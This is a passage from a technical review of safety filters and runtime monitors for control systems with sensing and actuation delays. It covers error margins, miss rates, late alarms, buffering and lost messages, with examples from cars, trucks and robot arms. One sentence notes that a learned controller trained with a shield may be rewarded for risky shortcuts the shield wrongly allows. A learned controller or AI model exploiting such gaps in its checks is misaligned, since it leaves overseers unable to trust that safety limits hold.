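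The same method covers sensor errors. In a test without delay by Molnar and colleagues, the filter overestimated the position of the car ahead by 1 m and its speed by 1 m/s, and the automated car broke its distance rule. With a margin for errors of up to 1.4 m and 1.4 m/s, the car kept to the rule. In this filter, such a margin adds about 1.9 m to the gap. If the same sensor errors were combined with a delay of 1 s and unknown braking of up to 2.5 m/s², the added gap would grow to about 5.4 m, because the speed error has a full second to build up into a position error.

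The effect of prediction error also depends on the filter's gain $\gamma$, which has been 3 so far. The extra gap is $\varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_v/\gamma$, and the permitted acceleration falls by $2\varepsilon_v + 2\gamma\varepsilon_s$, so a higher gain needs less road but stronger brakes. At a delay of 1 s, a gain of 1 requires 3.75 m of extra gap and lowers the acceleration limit by 7.5 m/s², while a gain of 6 requires only 1.7 m but lowers the limit by 20 m/s².

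The effect of a given prediction error also depends on the situation. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s and 44.1 m from 21 m/s. If the forecast is 20 m/s and the true speed is 1 m/s higher, the shield must leave about 4 m of extra distance to a fixed obstacle. If the forecast is 5 m/s, the same error requires only 1.1 m.

### When the error is larger than the margin

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the assumed 2.5 m/s². At a delay of 1 s, the forecast errors raise the permitted acceleration by 25 m/s², and the margin covers only half of that. The safety function $H = 2d - v$ can then fall faster than the barrier condition allows:

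$$\dot H \ge -3H - 12.5.$$

Once $H$ has dropped to $-12.5/3 \approx -4.2$ m/s, the right-hand side is zero and $H$ cannot fall further. If the brakes are strong enough to carry out the filter's commands, a car at 20 m/s may therefore get as close as 7.9 m to the car ahead, instead of staying the required 10 m behind. The original guarantee no longer holds, but the system stays within a somewhat larger set of states, whose size depends on the excess error.

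Control engineers call this property input-to-state safety. Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022), in *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, prove it for systems with an actuation delay. They treat a wrong prediction as a disturbance to the command: the filter issues a slightly different command from the one it would have issued with a perfect prediction. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible difference, including any other disturbance to the command, and let $b$ measure how strongly the command affects $h$. The disturbance can lower $\dot h$ by at most $|b|\delta$. To counter it, the filter enforces a stricter condition with an extra term $\sigma b^2$, which leaves

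$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h + \sigma b^2 - |b|\delta \ge -\gamma h - \frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma}.$$

The last step uses the smallest value that $\sigma b^2 - |b|\delta$ can take. So $h$ never falls below $-\delta^2/(4\gamma\sigma)$ if it starts above that value. Halving the error reduces the possible violation to a quarter. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the possible violation but requires stronger corrections.

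Molnar and colleagues tested this on a simulated truck with a 0.5 s delay, following a vehicle that braked to a stop. The truck had to keep a distance of 3 m plus two seconds of travel. The factor $\sigma$ grows as the truck approaches this limit, so the extra term adds 2 m/s² of braking at the limit and only 0.1 m/s² when the truck has 10 m to spare. This extra braking offsets command errors of up to 2 m/s². An error of 3 m/s² could leave the truck at most about 1.1 m short of the required distance, compared with 2.6 m by the general formula. At 15 m/s the required distance is 33 m, so a shortfall of 1.1 m would be harmless, but it would mean a collision if the rule required only that the vehicles not touch. Designers who know how large the violation could be can tighten the rule by that amount in advance.

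The truck test also compared a rough prediction with none. One controller ignored the delay and relied on the extra term to absorb its whole effect, but it braked hard and still broke the rule slightly. The other used a simple predictor, which assumed that the vehicle ahead would keep its current acceleration and left out a lag of 0.25 s in the truck's own response. This controller kept the truck safe with much gentler braking, because even a rough prediction was closer to the future state than the current state. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (2020) makes the same point about controlling infections with late data, where acting on old data without a prediction can considerably enlarge the set of possible states.

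*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes filters with an explicit threshold. If the disturbance stays below it, the original safe set holds. Above it, only an enlarged set does, and a system outside that set moves back towards it. Kiss and colleagues use this approach for delayed systems. They add a term $\mu|b|$ to the margin, so that the filter fully covers disturbances up to $\mu$ and only the excess matters. For constant $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the worst violation becomes

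$$h \ge -\frac{(\delta-\mu)^2}{4\gamma\sigma} \quad \text{when } \delta > \mu.$$

In practice, they reduce both terms as the plant moves away from the edge of the safe set, so the margin has little effect far from that edge.

They tested this margin on the earlier case, in which the car broke its distance rule because the predictor assumed a delay of 0.6 s instead of the true 1.2 s. This predictor looks only half as far ahead as it should, and it assumes the car has already carried out the older half of the queued commands when it has not. Because the car can accelerate or brake at no more than 1.96 m/s², the predicted speed could be wrong by up to 1.2 m/s. At the starting speeds of 20 and 14 m/s, the predicted gap was 3.6 m too large.

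With the margin, the filter intervened earlier and kept the car within both the distance and acceleration limits. This is encouraging for an error of 50%, but the vehicle ahead held a constant speed. Kiss and colleagues also chose the size of the margin by hand instead of calculating it from the delay error, so the test doesn't show how large a margin another vehicle would need.

A margin for a very uncertain delay can make the filter too cautious. Kim and colleagues simulated one truck following another with true delays of 0.1 to 0.5 s, while the filter initially allowed for an error of up to 2 s in its delay estimate. When that margin stayed fixed, the truck kept an average of 4.39 m further back than the rule required. When the filter narrowed the possible range of delays during the drive, the average fell to 0.51 m.

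### When the brakes cannot deliver the margin

A margin helps only if the machine can carry out the stricter commands. The car-following filter of Molnar and colleagues has no limit on braking, so we assume here that the car can brake at up to 5 m/s². The table shows the highest acceleration the filter permits when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead may brake at up to 2.5 m/s². A negative value means the car must brake at least that hard.

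| Predicted gap | No margin | Margin for a 0.5 s delay | Margin for a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 m/s² | −4.4 m/s² | −12.5 m/s² (impossible) |
| 11 m | 6 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | −6.5 m/s² (impossible) |
| 12 m | 12 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| 13 m | 18 m/s² | 13.6 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |

With the margin for a delay of 1 s and a predicted gap of 11 m, the filter has no permitted command. The car has broken no rule, and the car ahead may not be braking. The shield can still brake fully, but the barrier condition no longer guarantees that this is enough. At the edge of the safe set, where the predicted gap is 10 m, no command is permitted for any delay above about 0.55 s.

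Margins also make it harder to meet the condition of Kiss and colleagues that the distance rule and the acceleration limit must leave some correction that satisfies both. During braking, the distance rule sets an upper limit $c_{\max}$ on the correction and the acceleration limit sets a lower limit $c_{\min}$. The two margins, $m_d$ for distance and $m_a$ for acceleration, narrow this range from both ends, so a permitted correction exists only if

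$$c_{\min} + m_a \;\le\; c_{\max} - m_d.$$

Designers can always add a margin to either rule on its own, because nothing limits the correction from the other side. When both rules apply, adding margins may make otherwise compatible rules incompatible. Kiss and colleagues therefore recommend checking the condition with the margins included. If it fails, designers can change the ordinary controller so that it starts to brake earlier, which shifts both limits.

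*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) turns the remaining range of commands into a number that a filter can monitor while it runs. For a machine with one actuator, the safety rules, their margins and the actuator's limits together leave a single interval of permitted commands. Fikri calculates a reserve from the ends of this interval. If the reserve is negative, no command meets all these constraints. In a simulated stress test, a two-wheeled balancing robot with a torque limit of 1.18 N·m stayed safe under all 16 extreme combinations of model error, but its torque reached 1.173 N·m and the reserve fell to 0.007 N·m. Slightly larger errors could have left it without a permitted command. Fikri also derives a check that designers can run in advance over a region of states. The model has no delay, so a delayed filter would have to apply both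 tests to the predicted state and include the prediction error in the margins.

Monitoring the reserve reveals a conflict but doesn't prevent it. To prevent conflicts, the shield has to treat states with too little braking capacity as unrecoverable from the start, much as the algorithm for safety games removes dead ends. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) do this with a backup controller, as Singletary and colleagues do, but also allow for errors in the estimated state. They surround the backup controller's simulated path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true path, and accept a state only if the whole envelope obeys the safety rule and ends in the small safe region.

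Van Wijk and colleagues prove that a permitted command then always exists, despite the actuator limits and the estimation error. However, a wider envelope leaves fewer accepted states. Their work covers errors in the estimate of the current state, but not delays or disturbances to the plant. A delayed shield could start the simulation from its predicted state and use the prediction error as the initial width of the envelope, but this would need a new proof.

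### How much error a situation can absorb

No single accuracy figure is right for every shield, because the acceptable error depends on the spare distance, the strength of the brakes and the length of the delay. The car-following filter shows this directly. Suppose both cars have the same speed, the predicted gap exceeds the rule by $s$ metres, and the brakes can deliver $B$. A permitted command exists if

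$$2\varepsilon_v + 6\varepsilon_s \le 6s + B.$$

The third column of the table applies this condition to a forecast that is wrong only about position. The last column applies it to a forecast whose whole error comes from a car ahead that may brake at up to 2.5 m/s².

| Spare gap | Braking limit | Largest position error | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 m/s² | 0.33 m | 0.28 s |
| 0 m | 5 m/s² | 0.83 m | 0.55 s |
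| 2 m | 5 m/s² | 2.8 m | 1.2 s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s² | 5.8 m | 1.9 s |

A car can therefore tolerate a position error of 1 m if it has 2 m of spare gap, but not if it has none. These are upper limits, because having a command available now does not guarantee that another will be available a moment later. To guarantee this, the shield needs a safe set that accounts for the braking limit, as in the backup method.

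The controller's gains also matter because a controller that reacts strongly to small changes in the predicted state turns a small prediction error into a large command error. *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Input and Measurement Delays* (2026) similarly concludes that the accuracy a learned predictor needs for stability depends on the plant's dynamics, the gains of the controller and the state estimator, and the limits on the delays. Designers can reduce the required accuracy by lowering the speed, keeping a longer distance or fitting better brakes, which may be easier than improving the predictor when it forecasts human drivers.

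## How do prediction errors become missed violations?

A margin sized for the worst-case prediction error prevents missed violations only while errors stay within the assumed bound. Some forecasts have no such bound, since a camera, for example, can miss a pedestrian entirely. Other forecasts have a bound so large that the machine could hardly move if it kept the full margin. Designers then choose a smaller margin and accept that some errors will exceed it. The number of missed violations depends on the size of the errors, how often the shield checks, and how much time remains when it intervenes.

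### Misses, false alarms and late alarms

The clearance of an action here means the spare distance left once the action takes effect. For a car facing a fixed obstacle, this is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. If the clearance is negative, no later command can prevent the violation, and the shortfall in metres is the depth of the violation.

| | True clearance is zero or more | True clearance is negative |
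|---|---|---|
| Shield passes the action | Correct | Missed violation |
| Shield blocks the action | False alarm | Correct, if a safe alternative is left |

The condition in the last cell matters under a delay. In the earlier braking example with a delay of 1 s, a shield that steps in at 50 m instead of 60 m still lets the car hit the obstacle. A test that counts only alarms would record the late intervention as a successful detection. For safety it is a miss, although braking late does less harm than not braking at all.

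Some researchers define misses by risk instead of outcome because a monitor receives sensor readings, not the true state. In *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the risk after a series of readings is the average risk of the states the system might be in, weighted by their probabilities. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) calls a monitor correct if it raises an alarm for every series of readings, up to a fixed length, whose risk is too high and for no safe one. If a pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping into the road, braking is reasonable, but judged by outcome it is a false alarm seven times out of ten.

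### When an error exceeds the buffer

Suppose the shield blocks every action whose predicted clearance is below a buffer $c$. Let $e$ be the prediction error, counted as positive when the forecast is too optimistic. An action that leads to a violation of depth $d$ has a true clearance of $-d$ and a predicted clearance of $-d+e$. The shield passes it if

$$e \ge c + d.$$

The shield misses a violation only if its prediction overestimates the clearance by at least the buffer $c$ plus the depth of the violation. It wrongly blocks an action with true clearance $x \ge 0$ if the prediction error $e$ is less than $c - x$.

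To see what the delay does, suppose a forecast assumes that the car ahead will hold its speed. In reality that car keeps a constant acceleration over the delay window $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The error in its position is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma = \tau^2/2$ metres. Leaving speed errors aside, the probability of a miss is

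$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c+d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table uses a buffer of 0.5 m, except in the last column. A borderline action is one with a true clearance of zero, or just below.

| Delay | Standard deviation of the error | Misses, borderline action | Misses, violation 0.5 m deep | Buffer for 1% misses, borderline action |
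|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.125 m | 0.003% | Almost none | 0.3 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 16% | 2.3% | 1.2 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.1 m | 33% | 19% | 2.6 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 40% | 31% | 4.7 m |

Doubling the delay from 0.5 s to 1 s makes the errors four times as large but the borderline misses about 5,000 times as frequent. A miss requires an error of four standard deviations at 0.5 s, which is extremely rare, but only one standard deviation at 1 s.

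With a delay of 1 s, doubling the buffer from 0.5 m to 1 m cuts the share of borderline actions that the shield misses from 16% to about 2%. But the shield then blocks half of the actions that would have left 1 m of clearance, up from 16%, because the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. A more accurate forecast reduces both kinds of error. If the standard deviation of the forecast error falls to 0.25 m and the buffer stays at 0.5 m, the shield misses 2.3% of borderline actions and blocks 2.3% of those with 1 m of clearance. Shortening the delay to 0.7 s would have the same effect in this example.

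These percentages apply to a given action. The total number of misses also depends on how often the controller proposes something unsafe. Suppose violations of every depth are equally common, with a share $\rho$ of all proposals for each metre of depth. Adding up the misses over all depths gives

$$\rho\int_0^\infty P(e \ge c+d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e-c,\,0)\big].$$

The miss rate is therefore $\rho$ times the average amount by which errors exceed the buffer, counting errors smaller than the buffer as zero. If $\rho$ is 1% per metre and the delay is 1 s, a shield with a 0.5 m buffer misses one proposal in 2,400. A car that makes ten proposals a second would average one miss every four minutes. With a 1 m buffer, it would average one about every 39 minutes.

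### Why the average error is a poor guide

A forecaster's average error, which researchers often report, is a poor indicator of missed violations because, by the formula above, errors smaller than the buffer cause no misses, and neither do pessimistic errors of any size.

Bias in the forecast strongly affects how many violations the shield misses. With a buffer of 1 m and random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the shield misses 16% of borderline actions if the forecast is also 0.5 m too optimistic on average, but only 0.1% if it is 0.5 m too pessimistic, even though both forecasts have the same average absolute error.

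**Rare large errors** can cause missed violations even when the average error is low. A forecaster might be exactly right 99 times out of 100 and 10 m too optimistic the other time, perhaps because the camera failed to detect someone. Its average absolute error is only 0.1 m, compared with 0.4 m for an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Yet with a buffer of 1 m, the shield misses 1% of violations up to 9 m deep, while with the normal errors it would miss only 0.003% of violations 1 m deep. Increasing the buffer to 2 m would still leave the shield missing 1% of violations up to 8 m deep because of the rare errors.

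The situation in which an error occurs also matters. An error of 2 m is harmless on an empty road. Suppose a forecaster is wrong by 0.1 m in 99% of driving and by 2 m in the remaining 1%, when the car ahead brakes hard. The average error is only 0.12 m, but the large errors occur when the shield needs a good forecast. Training a controller with the shield in place could make this worse, because the controller may be rewarded for risky shortcuts that the shield mistakenly allows. Designers should therefore look at actions that leave little or no clearance and measure how often the forecast for them is too optimistic by more than the buffer.

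### Overestimating risk on purpose

Rare situations cause a related problem for monitors that learn probabilities from data. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of learning a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves randomly between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. One model estimated each probability as a single number from how often each move occurred in the data. The other stored an interval for each probability, and its monitor assumed the worst case, as the shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do.

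Skurka and colleagues compare both monitors with an ideal one, which estimates risk as well as the sensor readings allow. They call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never lower than the ideal monitor's, and they prove that the interval monitor is cautious whenever the true probabilities lie inside its intervals. A cautious monitor can still miss violations, because even the ideal monitor misses some when the sensor readings are misleading.

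In a test with two robots, one of which observed the other's position, the single-estimate monitor underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, usually slightly. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference became serious in a model built to include states that the system rarely enters. The single-estimate monitor had very few samples of those states and rated some high-risk cases as low-risk, while the interval monitor still had wide intervals there and overestimated the risk.

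On all but one of the tasks compared, the interval monitor missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which the learner was given only part of the state, so the proof did not apply. On the largest models, with more than 10,000 states, the results were inconclusive because none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal one.

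The systems in these tests had no sensing or actuation delay, although the monitors estimated the risk over the next 5 to 35 steps. On one robot task, the more cautious interval monitor needed 20 ms for each estimate, compared with 1.8 ms for the single-estimate monitor.

### Repeated checks

A shield usually has several chances to notice a developing violation. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle, the shield makes five checks while braking can still help, and each check has a 16% chance of missing the danger. If the errors are independent, all five checks miss only $0.16^5 \approx 0.01\%$ of the time. If all five checks make the same error, they still miss 16% of the time. For normally distributed errors, the cases in between are closer to the bad end than one might expect:

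| Correlation between any two errors | Chance that all five checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 1 | 16% |

Under a delay, errors in successive forecasts are likely to be strongly correlated. If the delay is 1 s and the shield checks every 0.1 s, successive forecasts cover windows that overlap by 0.9 s. When a driver starts to brake, these forecasts are all wrong in the same direction, and a sensing delay postpones the first reading that shows the braking. A second sensor of a different kind may therefore help more than checking twice as often.

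The calculation also assumes that a single block is enough to save the car, so the shield must keep control past the next check. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a lunar rover supervisor that uses a latch for this purpose. After the supervisor intervenes, it keeps the rover in a safe state for at least 2 s or until the rover is stable. Its designer added the latch to stop rapid switching between the controller and the shield.

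In other situations, a single dangerous action that passes the check is enough to cause a violation. Independent errors then make a violation more likely than correlated errors do. If a controller proposes a dangerous swerve ten times in a second and each check has a 16% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one gets through is 82% if the errors are independent and 16% if they are fully correlated.

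False alarms add up in the same way. If 0.1% of checks raise a false alarm, a shield that checks ten times a second raises 36 an hour. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the probability of any false alarm across all sampling times. Its monitors check whether a certificate, a function that should decrease on average as the system runs, actually does. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so experiments are needed to measure how well the monitors detect real problems.

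### A bound on misses despite correlated errors

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, bound the miss rate without modeling how errors within a run depend on each other. They study machines that rely on a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. The controller tolerates estimation errors up to a set size, and a larger error counts as a perception fault. A monitor receives a score for how unusual the images are and triggers a fallback plan if the score is too high.

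To keep the machine safe, the monitor must raise an alarm no later than the first fault. Sinha and colleagues therefore take only one score from each calibration run, the one at the first fault. Scores within a run are correlated, but the runs are independent of each other, so conformal prediction applies to these single scores. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded fault scores. If a fault occurs, the probability that no alarm comes in time is at most

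$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + D.$$

Here $\delta$ is a risk level the designers choose, and $n$ is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault. $D$ measures how much the situations at the first fault have changed since calibration, and equals the largest change in the probability of any event. If $D = 0$, the designers need at least 20 recorded faults for a total of 5%. With fewer, only a monitor that always raises an alarm meets the bound.

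Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the test runs also included bad weather. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they made 900 test runs for different risk levels, and the miss rate stayed within the bound at all of them. Even at a risk level of 5%, there were almost no false alarms. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

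The guarantee depends heavily on $D$, which nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions. $D$ is zero if the mix of conditions stays the same and the designers collect the calibration data with the same controller and a perfect monitor. Meeting these requirements is possible in a simulator but harder to ensure on a real runway.

The model has no sensing or actuation delay, and the controller always keeps a fallback plan ready from the previous step, so an alarm at the first fault is early enough. With a delay, the alarm would have to come earlier, and designers would probably have to calibrate on the score at the last moment when a command could still help. The images might look almost normal at that point, so catching the fault would mean more false alarms.

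### Only checks before the deadline count

Suppose the car ahead starts to brake at time 0, and the automated car must physically start braking by time $T$. The first reading that shows the danger reaches the shield after the sensing delay, and the shield must send its command at least one actuation delay before $T$. If the two delays add up to $\tau$, the shield has $T - \tau$ for useful checks. With $T = 1.5$ s and a check every 0.1 s, it has about 15 useful checks without delay, five with a total delay of 1 s, and none with a total delay of 1.5 s.

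A longer delay therefore increases misses because each forecast becomes less accurate and fewer checks come in time. In the example with normal errors and a buffer of 0.5 m, a delay of 0.5 s leaves ten checks that each miss 0.003% of borderline actions, while a delay of 1 s leaves five checks that each miss 16%.

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, formalize the timing requirements so that a computer can try to prove that the system checks its risk often enough and can return to a low-risk state within a fixed time. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) centers on the deadline for switching to a certified recovery mode. Its safety certificate holds only while the robot can still make that switch, so the software repeatedly computes the deadline.

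A guarantee that an alarm will come eventually is much weaker than a guarantee that it will come by a deadline. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) describes monitors that are certain to detect faulty behaviour, with a short expected detection time. But if detection times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.2 s, 8% of the alarms will take longer than 0.5 s.

The monitor's computing time also counts towards the deadline. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a monitor on a real robot took about 27 ms of the 100 ms available for each action, and none of 500 measured steps missed its deadline. Because the monitor ran in parallel with the robot's current action, it made the controller wait only 0.008 ms on average. But a warning still comes about 27 ms after the data it is based on, and designers have to include that time in the delay.

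A monitor's timing assumptions can cause it to miss violations even when it computes everything else correctly. *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Programs* (Nguyen, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues) studies programs that run on several computers whose clocks differ slightly. If the monitor makes different assumptions about the clocks than the program does, it can miss real bugs. A shield that combines sensor readings whose time stamps are inaccurate faces a similar risk.

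### Combining missed and late alarms

A useful risk figure has to include both missed and late alarms. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes an article by Kaczmarek that does this by treating the monitor as an imperfect sensor. The model uses the monitor's measured miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its detection times to bound the probability of a failure over a limited period. Of the monitor studies discussed here, this one addresses delay most directly, though the delay is the time the monitor takes to detect a problem.

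Such a model needs the whole distribution of detection times. For example, suppose a monitor misses a share $m = 0.02$ of hazards. For the rest, the detection time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 s, and the machine must start its correction within 1 s. If $\ell$ is the share of detected hazards whose alarms come too late, the probability that a hazard is not prevented is $m + (1-m)\,\ell$.

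| Total sensing and actuation delay | Time left to detect the hazard | Late alarms | Hazards not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 8% | 10% |
| 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 37% | 38% |

The monitor's miss rate is 2% in all three rows. Over a mission with ten independent hazards, the chance of at least one failure rises from 24% without delay to 65% with a delay of 0.5 s. A developer who measured only the miss rate would not see this increase.

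The calculation treats errors as random events with a stable rate. Al-Eryani points out that errors caused by an attacker who manipulates the sensor readings have no such rate, so such a bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

### Robot alarms that came too late

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often alarms come while a robot can still recover. The researchers tested two learned controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. During each attempt at a task, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps. The researchers later restored each state several times and let the robot either continue or first carry out a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm stops, puts down anything it may be holding and pulls back before the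 controller resumes.

A state counted as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%. The estimate was deliberately low because there were few repetitions. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 attempts failed, all by running out of time after 220 steps. If the robot could only continue, 14 of the 66 contained a recoverable state, and the last one typically came around step 44. With the manoeuvre, 33 contained one, and the last typically came around step 64. The deadline for an alarm therefore depends on the available responses as well as on the state of the robot.

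When continuing was the only response, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the failures where the two times could be compared. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, detected 88% of the OpenVLA-OFT failures, but on average only at step 133.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also compared the monitors with alarms at random times. For OpenVLA-OFT, about 73% of random alarms came too late as well, as one would expect if the last recoverable moment came at about step 60 of 220. A high share of late alarms may therefore mean that the chance to recover ends early, rather than that the monitor failed. A monitor's timing is only informative when compared with random alarms on the same attempts.

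The last recoverable moment is also less clear-cut than in the braking example, where a car that has passed its last braking point can no longer stop in time. When the researchers repeated the tests on 20 failures with more samples, the chance of recovery with the manoeuvre dropped and later rose again in eight of them.

The researchers also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, if each alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. In the two main tests, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. For the monitor that watched for progress on OpenVLA-OFT, the limit was 1.0%, because it detected failures late and so saved little time. Its designers had set it for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it reached 7.25% on new attempts. The monitors had mostly scored well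 on standard measures of detection and timing, but none saved time overall in these two tests. One did in some tests where the controller failed more often.

These limits apply only to tasks in which a failure just wastes time. If a missed violation means a collision and is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking an action is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds about 0.1%. The simulations also had no added sensing or actuation delay. With a delay of ten steps, an alarm would have to come ten steps earlier to trigger the same recovery.

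## What if the delay is unknown or keeps changing?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a delay that the designers know and that never changes. Real networks, processors and actuators can break this assumption in four ways:

| Case | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant but unknown | A hydraulic brake whose response time nobody has measured | Estimate the delay, and keep a margin while the estimate is poor |
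| Random, with a known maximum | An image-recognition program that slows down on crowded streets | Hold every message until the maximum delay has passed |
| Messages out of order | Readings that take different routes through a network | Time stamps |
| Lost messages | A radio link with interference | Plan for a longer delay, and keep a fallback on the machine |

### Holding every message until the maximum delay

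If the delay varies but has a known maximum, designers can make it constant by buffering. The sender time-stamps each message, and the receiver holds the message until its age equals the maximum delay. This requires the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree.

Lee and colleagues use buffering to train controllers under random delays. In an example like theirs, the maximum delay is three steps:

| Reading taken at | Delay | Arrives at | Buffer releases it at |
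|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 steps | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| Step 2 | 3 steps | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Step 3 | 1 step | Step 4 | Step 6 |

The reading from step 3 arrives before the one from step 2, but the buffer releases them in their original order, one per step. The shield therefore acts on old information. At step 4, it uses the reading from step 1, although the one from step 3 has just arrived.

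Buffering never makes a safety guarantee impossible, because the guarantee must cover the case in which every message takes the maximum delay, and the buffer changes nothing in that case. But buffering can make the shield stricter than necessary. In the grid example with a delay of one step, only "left" and "up" were safe given the reading (3,4) and the committed action "up". If a reading had arrived early and shown the robot at (3,5), "stay" would have been safe too.

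When a car approaches a fixed obstacle, buffering the readings doesn't make the shield more cautious if the model is exact, because the model can predict the car's current state from an old reading. Buffering does make the shield more cautious when the model can't predict something, such as when another car will brake. Suppose readings of the car ahead usually arrive after 0.2 s but can take 1 s, and that car may brake at up to 2.5 m/s². In the car-following filter described earlier, a reading that is 0.2 s old requires about 0.2 m of extra gap, and one that is 1 s old requires 2.1 m. With a buffer, the automated car always keeps the extra 2.1 m.

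A shield that predicts with a physical model can avoid this drawback by starting each prediction from the newest time-stamped reading. A shield that uses game tables would need a table for each possible delay, and would have to check that a safe action will remain available if the next readings are also late.

With commands, the delay can't be known in advance, so the shield has to allow for the maximum. Holding each command at the actuator until a set time at least fixes exactly when it takes effect.

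### What buffering costs a learned controller

Lee and colleagues tested buffering on six simulated robots. Each reading's delay was equally likely to be any number of steps from one to the maximum. The table gives results for the two-legged runner, which scored 8,608 without delay. DC/AC is an earlier learning algorithm for random delays.

| | Maximum of 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
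| Random delay, with buffering | 5,584 | 4,810 | 3,727 |
| Constant delay at the maximum, same algorithm | 5,213 | 4,282 | 3,063 |
| Random delay, DC/AC | 2,562 | 1,825 | 861 |

In theory the first two rows should match, because the buffered controller receives the same information as one with a constant delay. Lee and colleagues call the results "nearly identical". That is true of a four-legged robot, whose scores differed by at most 5%, but the runner's scores differed by 7% to 22%. Each score averages only five training runs, so chance may explain much of the gap.

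On a scale where random actions score 0% and the delay-free controller scores 100%, the buffered controllers averaged 91% with a maximum delay of five steps and 81% with a maximum of ten. With a maximum of twenty, the published scores work out to about 47%. Buffering at that maximum raises the average age of the readings from 10.5 steps to 20, which probably explains part of the loss.

Buffering wasn't always the best method. It scored 567 on balancing a pole on a cart with a maximum delay of 20 steps, while a method that used a learned model to forecast the present state scored 934. The pole is easy to model, which suggests that a shield with a good physical model would also gain little from a buffer.

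### Messages out of order or lost

Chen and colleagues describe what a controller receives over an unreliable network as an altered version of the game's full history. Delay cuts off the end of the history, message loss leaves gaps in the rest, and reordering shuffles it. Their game tables stay valid under reordering and limited loss.

If readings are time-stamped, handling them out of order is no harder than handling a varying delay. As long as no reading takes longer than $\delta$ steps, each one arrives by the time the table for $\delta$ steps requires it, even if later readings arrive first.

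A lost reading never arrives, so the shield has to rely on an older one. If the network can lose at most $k$ readings in a row, the shield always has a reading no more than $\delta + k$ steps old. Designers can therefore plan for a delay of $\delta + k$ steps, but the longer delay may rule out a safety guarantee. The robot in the 4-by-4 room could stay safe with a delay of one step but not one and a half, so planning this way would leave it without a guarantee if even one reading could go missing.

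The limit $k$ is also hard to justify for a radio link. Suppose the link carries ten messages a second and loses each one independently with a probability of 10%. Five losses in a row then occur about once every three hours. Interference usually lasts for a while, so real losses come in bursts, which makes long gaps more frequent than they would be if losses were independent.

If no limit on losses is certain, the designers can only bound the probability of a violation. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) does this for linear systems with random losses in both directions and a delay in one. It uses a control barrier certificate, a non-negative function $\mathbb{B}$ of the plant's state and input together with the controller's own versions of both. The function is below $\eta$ at every possible starting state and at least $\beta$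 in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most $c$ per step. A standard result of probability theory then gives

$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\beta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 100$ and $c = 0.01$, the bound is 3% over 200 steps but 21% over 2,000. The delay and the loss rates are part of the system's equations, so they determine how small $c$ can be.

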